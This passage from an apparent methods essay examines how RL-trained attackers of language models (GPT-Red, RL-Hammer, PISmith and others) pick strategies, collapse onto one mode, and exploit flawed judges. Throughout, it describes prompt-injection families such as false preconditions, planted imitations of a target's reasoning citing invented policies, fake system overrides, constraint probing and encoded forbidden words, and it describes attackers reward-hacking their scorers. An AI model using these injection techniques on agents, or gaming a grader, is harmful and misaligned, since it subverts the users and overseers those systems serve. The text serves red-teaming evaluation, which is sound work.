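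In the worked example, the average success rate before training is 14.3%. False preconditions have an advantage of 0.657 and a share of 0.01, so their push is about 0.007. Polite requests have a smaller advantage, 0.357, but a share of 0.09, so their push is about 0.032. At first, training widens the lead of polite requests over false preconditions, even though polite requests work less often. A run stopped partway could leave an attacker that mostly makes polite requests, and neither its shares nor its log ratios would rank the strategies correctly.

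Sinha and colleagues conclude that training inevitably collapses onto one outcome, even when two are equally good, because it always reinforces the more common one more. I think this is too strong for runs of ordinary length, since the advantages shrink towards zero as the average reward rises, and the lead then grows ever more slowly. But their argument does explain why an attacker can end up using one of two equally effective strategies much more often than the other.

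Chance also affects real training, because the attacker learns from samples. With the starting shares above, about 71% of groups of eight attacks would contain a success of some kind, but only about 6% would contain a successful false precondition. Whichever strategy happens to succeed in the first few groups becomes more common and so produces more of the later successes.

*PISmith* measured this narrowing in a standard GRPO run against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The attacker's entropy (the randomness of its word choices) collapsed while its reward was still close to zero, even though the run included a KL penalty.

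*PISmith*'s remedy is to replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which changes what an observer should measure. In the ideal case, an entropy bonus is equivalent to a penalty for drifting from a policy that treats every text as equally likely. The attacker's final probabilities would then follow the reward directly, and comparing them with the original language model's would be a mistake. In practice, no single β describes a run, because the bonus varies with the success rate and switches off once entropy is high enough. *PISmith* limits the bonus this way because an uncapped one produced incoherent text.

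*Learning to Inject* keeps the KL penalty but stops training on each pairing of attacker goal and user task as soon as one attack achieves the goal while the user's task also succeeds, or after 260 queries. The result shows which attack succeeded first, but gives little evidence of how it compares with others. The method also gives failed attacks partial credit by having another language model judge whether each new attack looks more promising than the best so far. This lets the attacker learn before its first success, but some of its preferences will then come from the other model's predictions of what should work.

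### When every attack fails

The formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*, gives the chance that the attacker learns anything from a group of *K* attacks, each of which succeeds with probability *s*. For a group of eight, that chance is about 57% when *s* = 0.1 and 0.8% when *s* = 0.001. A group of 64 raises the second figure to only 6%.

The value of *s* depends on the attacker as well as the target. It is the sum, over all strategies, of how often the attacker writes each one multiplied by how often it works. Suppose one strategy always works on a target and no other ever does, and the untrained attacker writes that strategy once in 10,000 attempts. Then *s* is 0.0001, and fewer than one group in a thousand provides any training signal. Training would probably stall, and the target would look very robust despite a serious weakness.

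*Climbing the Hill* calls this the cold-start problem and works around it by training the attacker against a sequence of increasingly strong targets. Before each stage, the method freezes the attacker and tests it against the candidate targets on the training tasks. It then picks the most robust target that the attacker can already beat at least occasionally. The sequence that worked was GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6-Luna, then GPT-5.6-Terra.

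The choice of earlier targets made a large difference. The table shows the share of test cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

| Targets in order of training | Success against the last target |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 45.0% |

After training against GPT-5-nano alone, the attacker failed in all 1,800 of its attempts against Terra. With the Luna stage added, it succeeded in 1.9% of single attempts and on 6.1% of tasks within ten attempts, which was enough for training against Terra to begin. *Climbing the Hill* notes that the 1,800 failures do not prove that success was impossible. By the statistical rule of three, they are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.17%.

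### What earlier targets leave behind

*Climbing the Hill* also prints the injection that each of four attackers wrote for the same task, in which an agent manages a user's code repositories and the attacker tries to make it post a comment somewhere else. The attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini writes in capital letters that the user's task is cancelled. The one trained on GPT-5-nano keeps the user's task but insists at length that the comment must come first, and warns what will happen otherwise. After the Luna stage, most of the threats are gone and the injection reads like a revised procedure. After the Terra stage, it is shorter still, and the comment appears as the first item in a rewritten version of the user's request.

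The paper argues that the attackers must have learned these strategies from the reward, because the prompt they all receive prescribes none. But that prompt does tell them to override the agent's current task and to sound authoritative and urgent, which is roughly what the GPT-4o-mini attacker does. Its blunt orders may come in large part from the prompt. The false precondition is better evidence of learning, because an attacker that uses it preserves the user's task and drops the urgency, contrary to its instructions.

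It is harder to say which target taught it that. Suppose each stage reached the penalised optimum with the same β, measuring drift from the attacker that entered the stage. Multiplying the three formulas together gives

final policy ∝ π₀(*x*) · exp[(*r*₁(*x*) + *r*₂(*x*) + *r*₃(*x*))/β]

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the attack's success rates against GPT-5-nano, Luna and Terra, and ∝ means "is proportional to". A strategy that worked 80% of the time on the two earlier targets and 20% on Terra would score 1.8 in total. A strategy that worked 90% of the time on Terra and never on the others would score only 0.9, so if the two were equally common at the start, the final attacker would favour the one that is much worse against Terra. The actual stages used *PISmith*'s entropy bonus, so the sum is only a guide, but each stage did start from the habits left by the one before.

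To learn about Terra in particular, the right baseline is the attacker as it stood just before the Terra stage. Measured from there, the printed examples suggest that Terra's contribution was to shorten the injection and fold it into the user's request, while the precondition itself was already present after GPT-5-nano. That is a conclusion from one task and one printed attack per attacker, so it is weak evidence. Nor were the changes useful only against Terra, since the Terra stage also raised the attacker's success against Luna from 87.5% to 93.8%. (The finished attacker also works against several models it never trained on.)

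RL-Hammer trains an attacker against an easy and a robust target at the same time. On average, the reward is a weighted sum of the attacker's success rates on both, so a strategy can become common by doing well on the easy one. In *Heads of Security*, every attacker aimed at a version of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, used the smaller Llama-3.1-8B as its easy target. If those attackers share a strategy, it may be because they all trained against the smaller model.

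### Mode collapse in practice

Perez and colleagues used a KL penalty, at three different strengths, to limit how much their attacker narrowed. The weakest penalty produced the success rate of over 40%, but 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", and most of those asked some version of what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied and about as effective as those written by paid human attackers. The formula predicts this trade-off between success and variety.

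The chatbot was clearly vulnerable to questions about being invisible, but this may not have been its worst weakness. The attacker began reinforcement learning from a model already fine-tuned on questions that had drawn offensive replies, so the share of its questions that were about invisibility should be compared with that model's share. A rise from one in a thousand to 78% would mean that these questions earned much more reward than others, whereas a rise from 30% would have needed only a modest advantage.

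RL-Hammer, which has no KL penalty, collapsed further. Wen and colleagues report that a trained attacker tends to use one pattern for every goal. In one case it left the goal's wording unchanged and put the same kind of sentences before and after it, so anyone could reuse those sentences as a template without the attacker. When they had a language model rate the attacks' similarity from 0 to 1, the score was 0.96. OpenAI's GPT-Red also narrowed this way when it trained against a single target.

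RL-Hammer learned different strategies when only the random seed changed. One attacker became polite and deferential, another became authoritative and commanding, and both were highly effective. Someone who had seen only the commanding attacker might have reported that the target defers to authority and resists courtesy. I think this is the clearest evidence against using a single attacker's favourite strategy to rank its target's weaknesses.

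### Why a missing strategy shows little

A genuine success exposes a weakness in the target, however the attacker came to favour the strategy. A strategy's absence from the attacker's output shows much less, because the attacker may never have written it, or may have written it a few times with some success and then lost it as another strategy took over. The absence is evidence about the target only if the attacker tried the strategy properly and it failed.

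The size of the training run makes the first possibility a serious one. The recipe in *Heads of Security* makes 40 passes through 310 goals, with eight attacks per goal each time, for a total of about 99,000 attacks. If the untrained attacker writes a strategy once in a million attempts, and training doesn't change that rate, the strategy has about a 9% chance of ever appearing. A strategy that it writes once in 10,000 attempts has about a 22% chance of appearing in the first pass, and after that the attacker may already have narrowed to fewer strategies.

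Training can also remove strategies that the attacker used to have. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pattern in which language models trained on tasks with checkable answers become more accurate on a single attempt but often less likely to solve the task within many attempts. The models also tend to forget earlier skills. The paper doesn't study attackers, but an attacker is also rewarded for a checkable result. It is therefore worth keeping the untrained attacker, several intermediate versions and the log of attacks from training, since any of these may contain a successful strategy that the final version no longer uses.

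Perez and colleagues treat an absence of failures as evidence of low risk only for the kinds of input the attacker produces, and they warn that biases in the attacking model limit which kinds those are. The direct remedy is to write attacks of the kinds it doesn't produce, by hand or with another model, and try them on the target.

### Training attackers whose shares mean more

If an attacker wrote each strategy in proportion to how well it works, its output would be much easier to interpret. In the worked example, the shares would be 7% for blunt orders, 36% for polite requests and 57% for false preconditions, regardless of which strategies the untrained attacker preferred.

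Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, aim to produce outputs in proportion to their reward. Sinha and colleagues describe them as building each output step by step and learning to satisfy a balance condition at each step, which leads to these proportions. Lee and colleagues have applied GFlowNets to red-teaming attackers. The meaning of the proportions still depends on the reward. For example, if the reward includes a term for how natural the text is according to a language model, the proportions will partly reflect that model's habits.

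Sinha and colleagues propose a simpler change to GRPO, dividing each reward by its outcome's share of the group. Suppose all eight attacks in a group succeed, six of them error messages and two legal notices. Every reward is 1, so ordinary GRPO learns nothing from the group. With the change, each error message gets a reward of 1/(6/8), or about 1.33, and each legal notice gets 1/(2/8), or 4. The group average is 2, so legal notices become more likely and error messages less likely. On a small grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled on one region, as did FlowRL, a method related to GFlowNets. The modified version found all four.

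For attackers, the difficulty is deciding what counts as the same outcome. If every differently worded attack is its own outcome, each makes up an eighth of the group, so every reward grows by the same factor and the change has no effect. For the change to work, someone has to sort attacks into strategies during training, which requires much of the knowledge the attacker was supposed to provide.

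GX-Chen and colleagues avoid the need for such sorting. Among outputs whose reward is above a threshold, their method raises the reward of those that the reference policy rarely produces, by just enough to make all of them equally likely. In their tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules, this increased variety without reducing quality. An attacker trained this way should be better at revealing how many different attacks work. But how often it used each attack would no longer show which works best, since all attacks above the threshold would be equally likely. Because the method equalises the probability of individual texts, a strategy with many possible wordings would still take up more of the output than one with few.

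The most practical remedy is to train several attackers with different seeds. If a single run has a 20% chance of ending on a particular strategy, ten independent runs have an 89% chance of finding it. Researchers should report the strategies for each run separately. *Heads of Security* averages the results of its adaptive attacks over five runs, which gives a steadier success rate but doesn't show whether the runs succeeded in the same way.

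When attackers trained with different random seeds find the same strategy, their agreement rules out luck but not the influence of the starting model, because every run starts from the same reference policy. If ten such attackers all write false preconditions, the target may be especially vulnerable to them, or the starting model may write them readily. Repeating the training with a different starting model and attacker prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

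## When the attacker exploits its scoring instead of the target

Attackers that differ in seed, starting model and prompt may still share a judge. If they all use the same strategy, they may be exploiting a flaw in the judge's scoring rather than a weakness in the target.

Suppose an attack really succeeds with probability *s*. The judge recognises a real success with probability η (its sensitivity) and mistakes a failure for a success with probability φ (its false-positive rate). The attack's average reward is then

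*s* · η + (1 − *s*) · φ

Suppose the judge credits real successes at rate η and failures at a lower rate φ. If both rates are the same for every attack, the attacks that work most often still get the highest average reward. This can fail when φ depends on the attack. In a hypothetical case, an attack that works half the time and never misleads the judge gets an average reward of at most 0.5. An attack that never works but misleads the judge 60% of the time gets 0.6, so training favours it. In GRPO, a lone false success in a group gets the same large advantage as a real one. Against a robust target, where real successes are rare, an attacker may therefore learn the judge's faults first.

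Beutel and colleagues' jailbreak attackers exploited their scoring instead of the target when they learned to trigger a classifier. Such attacks can mislead a reader about the target's weaknesses, and so can attacks shaped by unclear task rules or badly chosen bonuses.

### Ambiguous instructions

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) prints attacks from OpenAI's trained attackers alongside the rules the targets had to follow. For direct injections, a program checks whether the target's reply breaks one of these rules.

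One target had to keep a PIN and a password secret and avoid Unicode emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The checking program counts such a reply as a violation, although the secrets are safe and few people would consider ordinary Chinese writing to be emojis or symbols. Wallace and colleagues call these inputs edge-case prompts and say they are a common trick of their attackers. The fault lies in a loosely worded rule and its check, but someone who saw only the success rate might conclude that the target abandons its developer's rules in another language.

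Two other examples come closer to exposing a real weakness. In one, the rules required valid JSON, a data format with nested brackets, and the attacker asked for at least 50 levels of nesting. Language models count poorly, so the target may leave brackets unmatched. The target does fail here, but its failure to count reveals little about whose instructions it obeys.

In the other case, the target had to report the first car brand in "the attacker's message". The attacker named two brands but labelled only the second as its message, and the target reported the second. That reply is arguably reasonable, because the rule doesn't cover such labels. But in the attacker's own trials, four versions with labels in square brackets each worked five times out of five, while a version with XML tags worked only once in five. The unclear rule alone doesn't explain this difference, which suggests that something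 about the target also contributed to the result.

In one of OpenAI's training runs, the attacker specialised in edge-case prompts, and its attacks now serve as a test of robustness. GPT-5.6 did substantially better than GPT-5.1 on tests of this type. Some of that gain may be real, but a target can also raise its score by learning how the checking programs apply their rules, for example by declining to answer in Chinese.

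### Attacks that no outsider could carry out

If an attacker could rewrite the target's search tool or the file that holds the user's standing instructions, it could win without revealing any weakness that an outsider could exploit. Wallace and colleagues therefore let GPT-Red change only a single tool response or a few unprivileged files. Programs and language models check the attacks for requirements such as length and format, and an invalid attack earns no reward. An image that replaces a document must keep the facts the target needs to fulfill the user's request.

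For jailbreaks, the reward measures how close the reply comes to a maximally harmful answer. An attacker could exploit this by putting the harmful content in its own message and asking only for a translation. The reply would score highly, but the user would learn nothing new. Wallace and colleagues reject such attacks and any that don't resemble a plausible user conversation.

These rules make the attacker's successes more meaningful, but they also limit what it can find. Its output will be missing any strategy that the rules forbid, however vulnerable the target is to it, and any legitimate strategy that the checks wrongly reject.

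### Bonuses for variety

Wen and colleagues added a bonus for variety to stop RL-Hammer from using one pattern for every goal, and they tried several ways of measuring variety. Lower similarity scores in the table mean more varied attacks.

| Bonus based on | Word overlap (BLEU) | Embedding similarity | Similarity rated by a language model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
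| Word overlap | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embeddings | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Language model's rating | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |

Each bonus greatly improved the attacker's score on the measure it rewarded. But when Wen and colleagues read the attacks, they often found the same strategy with superficial changes. The attacker with the word-overlap bonus varied capitalization and swapped words. The attacker with the embedding bonus opened each injection with a different irrelevant question, then repeated the same core.

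A second automatic measure helps only if the attacker's trick doesn't distort it too. Embedding similarity exposed the first trick by rising from 0.65 to 0.72. The irrelevant questions were harder to catch because they also cut the language model's similarity rating from 0.96 to 0.01, even though that rating played no part in the reward. It took a human reader to notice them.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, report that the red-teaming system for Google's Gemini 4 earns its reward for new manipulation techniques rather than new wordings. This reward is closer to what someone studying the attacker's strategies wants, but it still depends on a judgment about what counts as a new technique, and an attacker can exploit that judgment too.

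Even a small bonus can dominate training. When Wen and colleagues added a small reward for correctly formatted output, whether or not the attack worked, the attacker learned to produce the right format at the expense of attacking successfully.

### The errors each kind of judge invites

Programs are good scorers when success leaves an exact trace, such as a tool call with particular parameters, but they make mistakes in cases their rules don't anticipate. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a scorer that searched replies for a harmful phrase and reported many jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the phrase. The paper estimates that common pattern-matching scorers recognise 90% of real successes but also flag 30% of harmless replies. If 5% of attempts really succeed, such a scorer would correctly flag 4.5% of attempts (0.9 × 0.05) and wrongly flag 28.5% (0.3 × 0.95), so about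 six in seven reported jailbreaks would be false.

Model judges can assess things that a program can't, such as whether an agent concealed a harmful action from its user. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four such judges with 6,642 human labels, covering five attacks on four open-weight models. On average, the judges were only slightly better than a coin toss. The test was hard because people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals. But attackers are rewarded for flagged replies, so accuracy matters most there.

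An attack can exploit the judge's score without learning from it. Schwinn and colleagues point out that sampling many replies is enough to produce false successes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 such replies.

Model judges also miss real successes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its evaluator against 600 human-labelled jailbreak attempts. The evaluator wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and 33% of those in biology. An attacker trained with this evaluator would get no reward for about a quarter of its real successes, and if those shared a strategy, the attacker might stop using it. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) found the opposite bias when people inspected what agents had done. Its two judges agreed with the human reviewers in 94% and 98%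 of cases, and in every disagreement the judge had counted a failure as a success.

*ATTCK-R* (2026) notes that when an attacker in a long conversation plans each turn using the judge's verdict on the previous one, a single wrong verdict can redirect the rest of the attack.

Rubrics give a model judge explicit criteria, so they can cover goals that have no detector. Padmakumar and colleagues had one language model write a rubric for each goal and another apply it. In some runs the target was also the judge, so an attack that confused it might also have made its scoring wrong. They then tested the attackers on unseen goals, using separate detectors from garak, an open-source tool for finding vulnerabilities in language models. The trained attackers still did better than the untrained one, so it is unlikely that they had learned only to exploit the judge's scoring.

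Graded scores, which give partial credit, may reward progress towards the wrong goal. Nasr and colleagues attacked a defence called StruQ with a score that rose as the target became more likely to produce a chosen string. Their attacker could also choose the string, and it learned to pick one and repeat it many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. The resulting high score was not useful evidence about the defence.

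### The same targets under different rewards

Changing the reward can also change which target looks weakest. In the ICML workshop paper *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose how a helper model should rewrite a jailbreak template, for example by shortening or rephrasing it. They used two rewards. The graded reward was the average embedding similarity between the target's replies and reference answers to the harmful questions. The all-or-nothing reward was 1 for a similarity above 0.7 and 0 otherwise.

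| Target | Unmodified requests | All-or-nothing reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 63.1% | 46.4% |
| Tiny-aya-global | 38.8% | 59.2% | 49.4% |

Under the all-or-nothing reward, attacks succeed most often against Qwen3-4B. Under the graded reward, they succeed most often against Tiny-aya-global, though by a small margin. Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that graded rewards help against targets that refuse so often that full successes are rare. In support of this, the graded reward did better in every combination once they added models that filter prompts and replies. But Qwen3-4B complied with fewer unmodified requests than Llama-3.2-3B, and the all-or-nothing reward still worked much better against it, so refusal rates alone probably don't explain the difference.

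The attacker's success also depended on other parts of the set-up. Longer attack sequences worked better against the Llama models but worse against Qwen. Doubling the number of rewriting options from five to ten lowered success, even though the original five were still available. An attacker may therefore fail because the search was too hard to learn.

The similarity reward is also flawed because some of its reference answers may be refusals, as Mohammedalamen and colleagues acknowledge. Those answers came from an older model, Vicuna. If the target refuses the same question, the attacker could earn a reward. The paper's final success measure excludes replies that contain refusal words, but the training reward does not.

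### Rescoring, checking and replaying

Three checks help distinguish faults in the judge from weaknesses in the target. They should cover each strategy separately, because an average can hide a strategy that succeeds only by misleading the judge.

1. Rescore the attacks with an independent judge, preferably of a different type.
2. Have people check a random sample of the attacks, including some that the original judge marked as failures. They need to see the target's instructions and actions as well as its reply.
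3. Replay the attacks on other targets under the original judge, so that only the target changes.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran the first check on prompted attackers. Five judges from different companies reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted only those that at least four confirmed. The confirmed share ranged from 15.5% for one method against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to 93.8% for another against Fable 5.1. The scorer that guided the search also varied, so these shares can't be used to rank the models. One judge called 20% of the replies harmful, while the other four each called between 58% and 67% harmful.

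*Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) found that requiring several judges to agree reduced false successes but also made them miss harmful replies more often. Disagreement between judges can also be informative. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes a method that searches for texts that one reward model scores highly and others do not, treating the disagreement as a sign that the first model has been fooled.

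To see how the checks work together, suppose the judge for the bicycle page only searches the summary for "daily exercise". The attacker uses two strategies. One is the false precondition. The other is an instruction so blatant that the target quotes it in a warning to the user, and the quote triggers the judge. The numbers below are invented, with 100 attacks per strategy on each target.

| | False preconditions | Blatant instructions |
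|---|---|---|
| Successes according to the original judge | 60 | 80 |
| Of those, confirmed by an independent judge | 54 | 8 |
| Real successes among 20 reported successes checked by people | 18 | 2 |
| Real successes among 20 reported failures checked by people | 1 | 0 |
| Successes on a second target, original judge | 12 | 76 |
| Successes on a third target, original judge | 9 | 83 |

The human checks suggest about 60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.05 = 56 real successes for false preconditions and 80 × 0.1 = 8 for blatant instructions, which reverses the original ranking. Samples of 20 are small, but the ranking stays reversed even at the unfavourable ends of the 95% confidence intervals, with about 41 real successes among the 60 reported for false preconditions and 25 among the 80 for blatant instructions. The false precondition exposed a weakness that the other two targets largely lack, while the blatant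 instruction exposed a fault in the judge.

Other patterns need different explanations:

| Independent judge | People | Replay on other targets | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms | Confirm | Mostly fails | A weakness particular to this target |
| Confirms | Confirm | Mostly works | A weakness the targets share |
| Rejects | Reject | Mostly works | A fault in the original judge |
| Rejects | Reject | Mostly fails | A fault in the original judge, triggered by this target's style of reply |
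| Rejects | Confirm | Either | The independent judge misses real successes |
| Confirms | Reject | Either | Both judges have the same fault |
| Either | Disagree with one another | Either | The task's rules are unclear |

Replay is the weakest of the three checks on its own. Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine frozen targets and found that attacks on one often failed on the others, which they take as evidence that the attacker had tailored its attacks to each target. That is plausible, but a flaw in the judge can produce the same pattern. For example, if only one target quotes the instructions it refuses, a judge that searches for a phrase from those instructions will mistake only that target's refusals for successful attacks.

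When the checks suggest that the attacker is exploiting the judge, the best way to confirm it is to correct the judge and retrain the attacker. If the strategy disappears, it probably depended on the old scoring. If it survives and people confirm that its successes are real, it has also exposed a weakness in the target.

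## Reading attacks by hand and grouping them

After the scoring checks have removed false successes, the simplest way to sort the remaining attacks into strategies is to read them. A reader needs no access to the attacker's weights and can notice patterns that nobody had thought to measure, such as the irrelevant opening questions in RL-Hammer's attacks. But readers tend to find the patterns they expect, so careful labelling follows a procedure that limits this bias.

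### A labelling procedure

The first step is to draw a sample that covers every stage of training, because the finished attacker may have dropped strategies that used to work. A good sample also includes failed attacks, because a feature that is just as common among failures probably doesn't explain the successes. A reader of 100 randomly chosen attacks has a 13% chance of missing a strategy that makes up 2% of the total. Reading 300 reduces that chance to about 0.2%.

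Next, the researcher replaces each statement of the attack's goal with a neutral marker. Otherwise readers may group attacks by goal, such as encouraging exercise or stealing files, instead of by strategy. Masking the goal can also remove part of the strategy, as it would for the attacker trained against GPT-5.6-Terra, which folded its task into a rewritten version of the user's request. The researcher should also hide each attack's training stage and outcome, since readers who know that an attack came late in training may see it as more sophisticated.

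Readers then need written definitions of the categories. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) gives each category a definition and a list of typical signals. It also labels every attack twice, once for how the attacker searches for a working prompt and once for how the prompt packages the harmful request. In their survey of prompt injections, Damianakis and Psounis classify how an injection is built by the part of the text it relies on: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how legible it is to inspection, the reason to comply, the situation or role it describes, or the form it requires for the reply. An injection that states a false precondition relies on the reason to comply. If it is presented as an error message, it also relies on the apparent source.

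Keeping different kinds of label separate matters when a new type of attack appears. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-Red found injections that simulated agents copied into their own emails and files. Self-replication is what an attacker wants the agent to do, and it could be combined with almost any construction. If "self-replicating" and "false precondition" were in the same list, someone reading the attacks would have to choose between them even when both may be correct.

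An attack can fit several categories, even within one kind of label. When *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) sorted the entries to a public competition into 27 strategies, the average attempt used four. So it is better for readers to answer yes or no for each category than to pick one category per attack. Two readers should first label a trial batch, discuss their disagreements and revise the definitions. They should then label a fresh batch independently, because measuring agreement on attacks they have already discussed would overstate how reliable the labels are.

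### Measuring agreement

Two readers will agree on some attacks by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two readers each decide whether 100 attacks use a false precondition, and each says yes to 50. If they answered at random in those proportions, both would say yes to 25% of the attacks and no to another 25%, so they would agree on 50%. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect.

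Mode collapse makes kappa harder to use. Suppose each reader now says yes to 90 of the 100 attacks, and they again agree on 80. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11. Each reader said no to ten attacks, and the 20 disagreements account for all of these, so both readers said yes in all 80 agreements. They agree that one strategy dominates but agree on none of the exceptions, which is where a rare second strategy would be. Mixing in attacks from earlier in training gives a more balanced sample and a fairer test of the definitions.

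Agreement also depends on how broad a category is. In *JailMeter* (2026), three people used the same criterion to judge the target's replies to 100 harmful questions. Their agreement was 0.86 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two readers. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) had six language models sort attacks by subject. Their agreement was at least 0.60 on narrow subjects such as keylogging and password cracking, but only 0.37 on malware, which overlaps with several other subjects. Strategy labels such as "false authority" probably overlap too, so agreement on them is likely to be closer to the figure for malware.

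Two readers can agree closely on how to label attacks even when the labels don't identify why the attacks succeed. For example, both may reliably spot capital letters in attacks that work for some other reason.

### GPT-Red

GPT-Red is the largest published case of an attacker whose strategies people have read and described. It started as GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent production GPT-5 model.

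Wallace and colleagues trained it by self-play, in which the attacker and a varied group of targets learn at the same time. A round works as follows:

1. The training program draws a scenario and a target, then chooses where the attack will go (a search result, for example) and what it must achieve.
2. GPT-Red sees some of the context, typically the user's latest message and the text it will replace. It writes draft attacks as files.
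3. It tries the drafts on the target through a tool that returns the target's behaviour, often with token probabilities. It can also write programs that test many variants.
4. It submits one attack. If the attack is valid, the program inserts it and the target carries on with its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the target earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. Both then learn from the result.

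The third step affects what a reader can conclude from a submitted attack, because the attack reflects both GPT-Red's trained habits and whatever happened to work in that round's tests. The discarded drafts would be unusually useful to a reader because they include near-identical attacks with different outcomes.

OpenAI's post *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026) describes a test of the finished attacker against GPT-5.1, using scenarios from a human red-teaming competition. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. Some of that gap comes from being able to test drafts. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, prompted to write a single attack without testing it, did about as well as people, and did much better once it could query the target.

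### The order of strategies

Early in training, GPT-Red's attacks simply told the target to ignore its instructions or posed as new system messages. Later, more complex attacks appeared that imitate the target's own private reasoning. The planted text reads like notes the target has already made, often citing an invented policy that calls for the harmful action, and the target apparently takes them for its own. According to OpenAI, an early version of GPT-Red found this family, which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. (OpenAI has since trained GPT-5.6 to resist it.)

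Wallace and colleagues name several other families of attacks. In constraint probing, the attacker pretends to respect a rule and asks for help checking compliance, with the request worded so that the answer reveals the secret. In format obfuscation, the attacker encodes a forbidden word so that the target encounters the word only while working out the answer.

Some of the paper's findings rest on measurements and others on reading:

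| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red breaks more scenarios than people do | Measured |
| The attacker's success dips and recovers during self-play | Measured, in smaller controlled runs |
| Later attackers do better against nearly every version of the target | Measured |
| Attacks found on one of nine targets do not always work on the others | Measured, in an early run |
| Simple overrides come early and imitated reasoning late | Reading |
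| Attacks vary even within a single scenario | Reading |
| Training against a single target often causes mode collapse | Preliminary experiments, reported without figures |

The order of strategies is a claim about how often each one appeared at each stage, but Wallace and colleagues give no counts, category definitions or agreement scores to support it. The claim is plausible, and labelling a few hundred attacks from each stage would be enough to check it.

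Counts alone wouldn't explain the order in which the strategies appeared, though. Wallace and colleagues think the targets learned to resist each strategy, so the attacker had to find another. But a complex imitation may also take longer to discover, even against a target that never changes. Their measurements give this explanation some support, because later attackers also did better against early targets. If the late strategies account for that advantage, they would have worked from the start. Training an attacker against a frozen target and labelling its attacks at each stage would help separate the two explanations.

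Self-play also makes any single attack harder to interpret. A strategy that was common halfway through training points to a weakness in the targets at that time, which the final targets may no longer have. Each attack in the sample therefore needs a record of which version of the target it beat.

### Collapse and the nine-target replay

Training against a single target made collapse more likely, and so did training the attacker while the target stayed fixed. Wallace and colleagues found that adding more targets helped, especially targets that each resist different kinds of attack, because no single strategy then works on all of them.

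In addition to the run that specialised in edge-case prompts, OpenAI had one that specialised in imitated reasoning and another in fake conversations containing system overrides. Like RL-Hammer's polite and commanding attackers, these runs suggest that the strategy one attacker specialises in does not reveal all of a target's weaknesses.

An attack can fail to transfer between models even when its underlying strategy works on both. In Go, the ring attacker won few games against other programs that human players could beat with the same ring strategy. Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks across nine frozen targets and take the poor transfer as evidence that their attacker tailored its attacks. The replay measured only whether individual attacks transfer, so two targets might both be weak to imitated reasoning but respond to different wordings of it.

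Selection can also make attacks look more specialised than they are. Suppose every draft works half the time on every target. The attacker tests several drafts on one target and submits one that worked. That attack will work only half the time on the other targets, so it looks specialised to the first. A fair comparison reruns the attack on the original target, where it would also work half the time.

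### Reading with expectations

OpenAI prints eight randomly chosen injections from GPT-Red. At least three imitate the target's reasoning, and two of those also contain an invented system rule. Another sets a false precondition by posing as a failed software check that the target must fix before continuing. A reader focused on imitated reasoning could reasonably group the first three together, while one focused on authority could reasonably classify the two with invented rules as system overrides.

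Earlier lists also influence which strategies readers recognise, and can help them judge which are new. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) had already listed a strategy similar to imitated reasoning, which OpenAI describes as a novel class of attack. Human competitors invented justifications meant to convince a model that it had already approved the action in its own reasoning. GPT-Red may have found this kind of attack independently, as Wallace and colleagues say, or it may have drawn on something in GPT-5.5's training data. Counting how often GPT-5.5 imitates the target's reasoning in the same scenarios, without further training, would give the baseline needed to tell how much the reward contributed.

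Mixing in attacks from the untrained attacker without telling the readers can test whether they find strategies because they expect to. If they find the supposedly learned strategy just as often in those attacks, training probably didn't produce it.

### Slingshot

When Nellessen and Kachman read the attacks from Slingshot, the attacker they trained for *David vs. Goliath*, they found short passages that resemble commands to a machine. They had expected elaborate social engineering.

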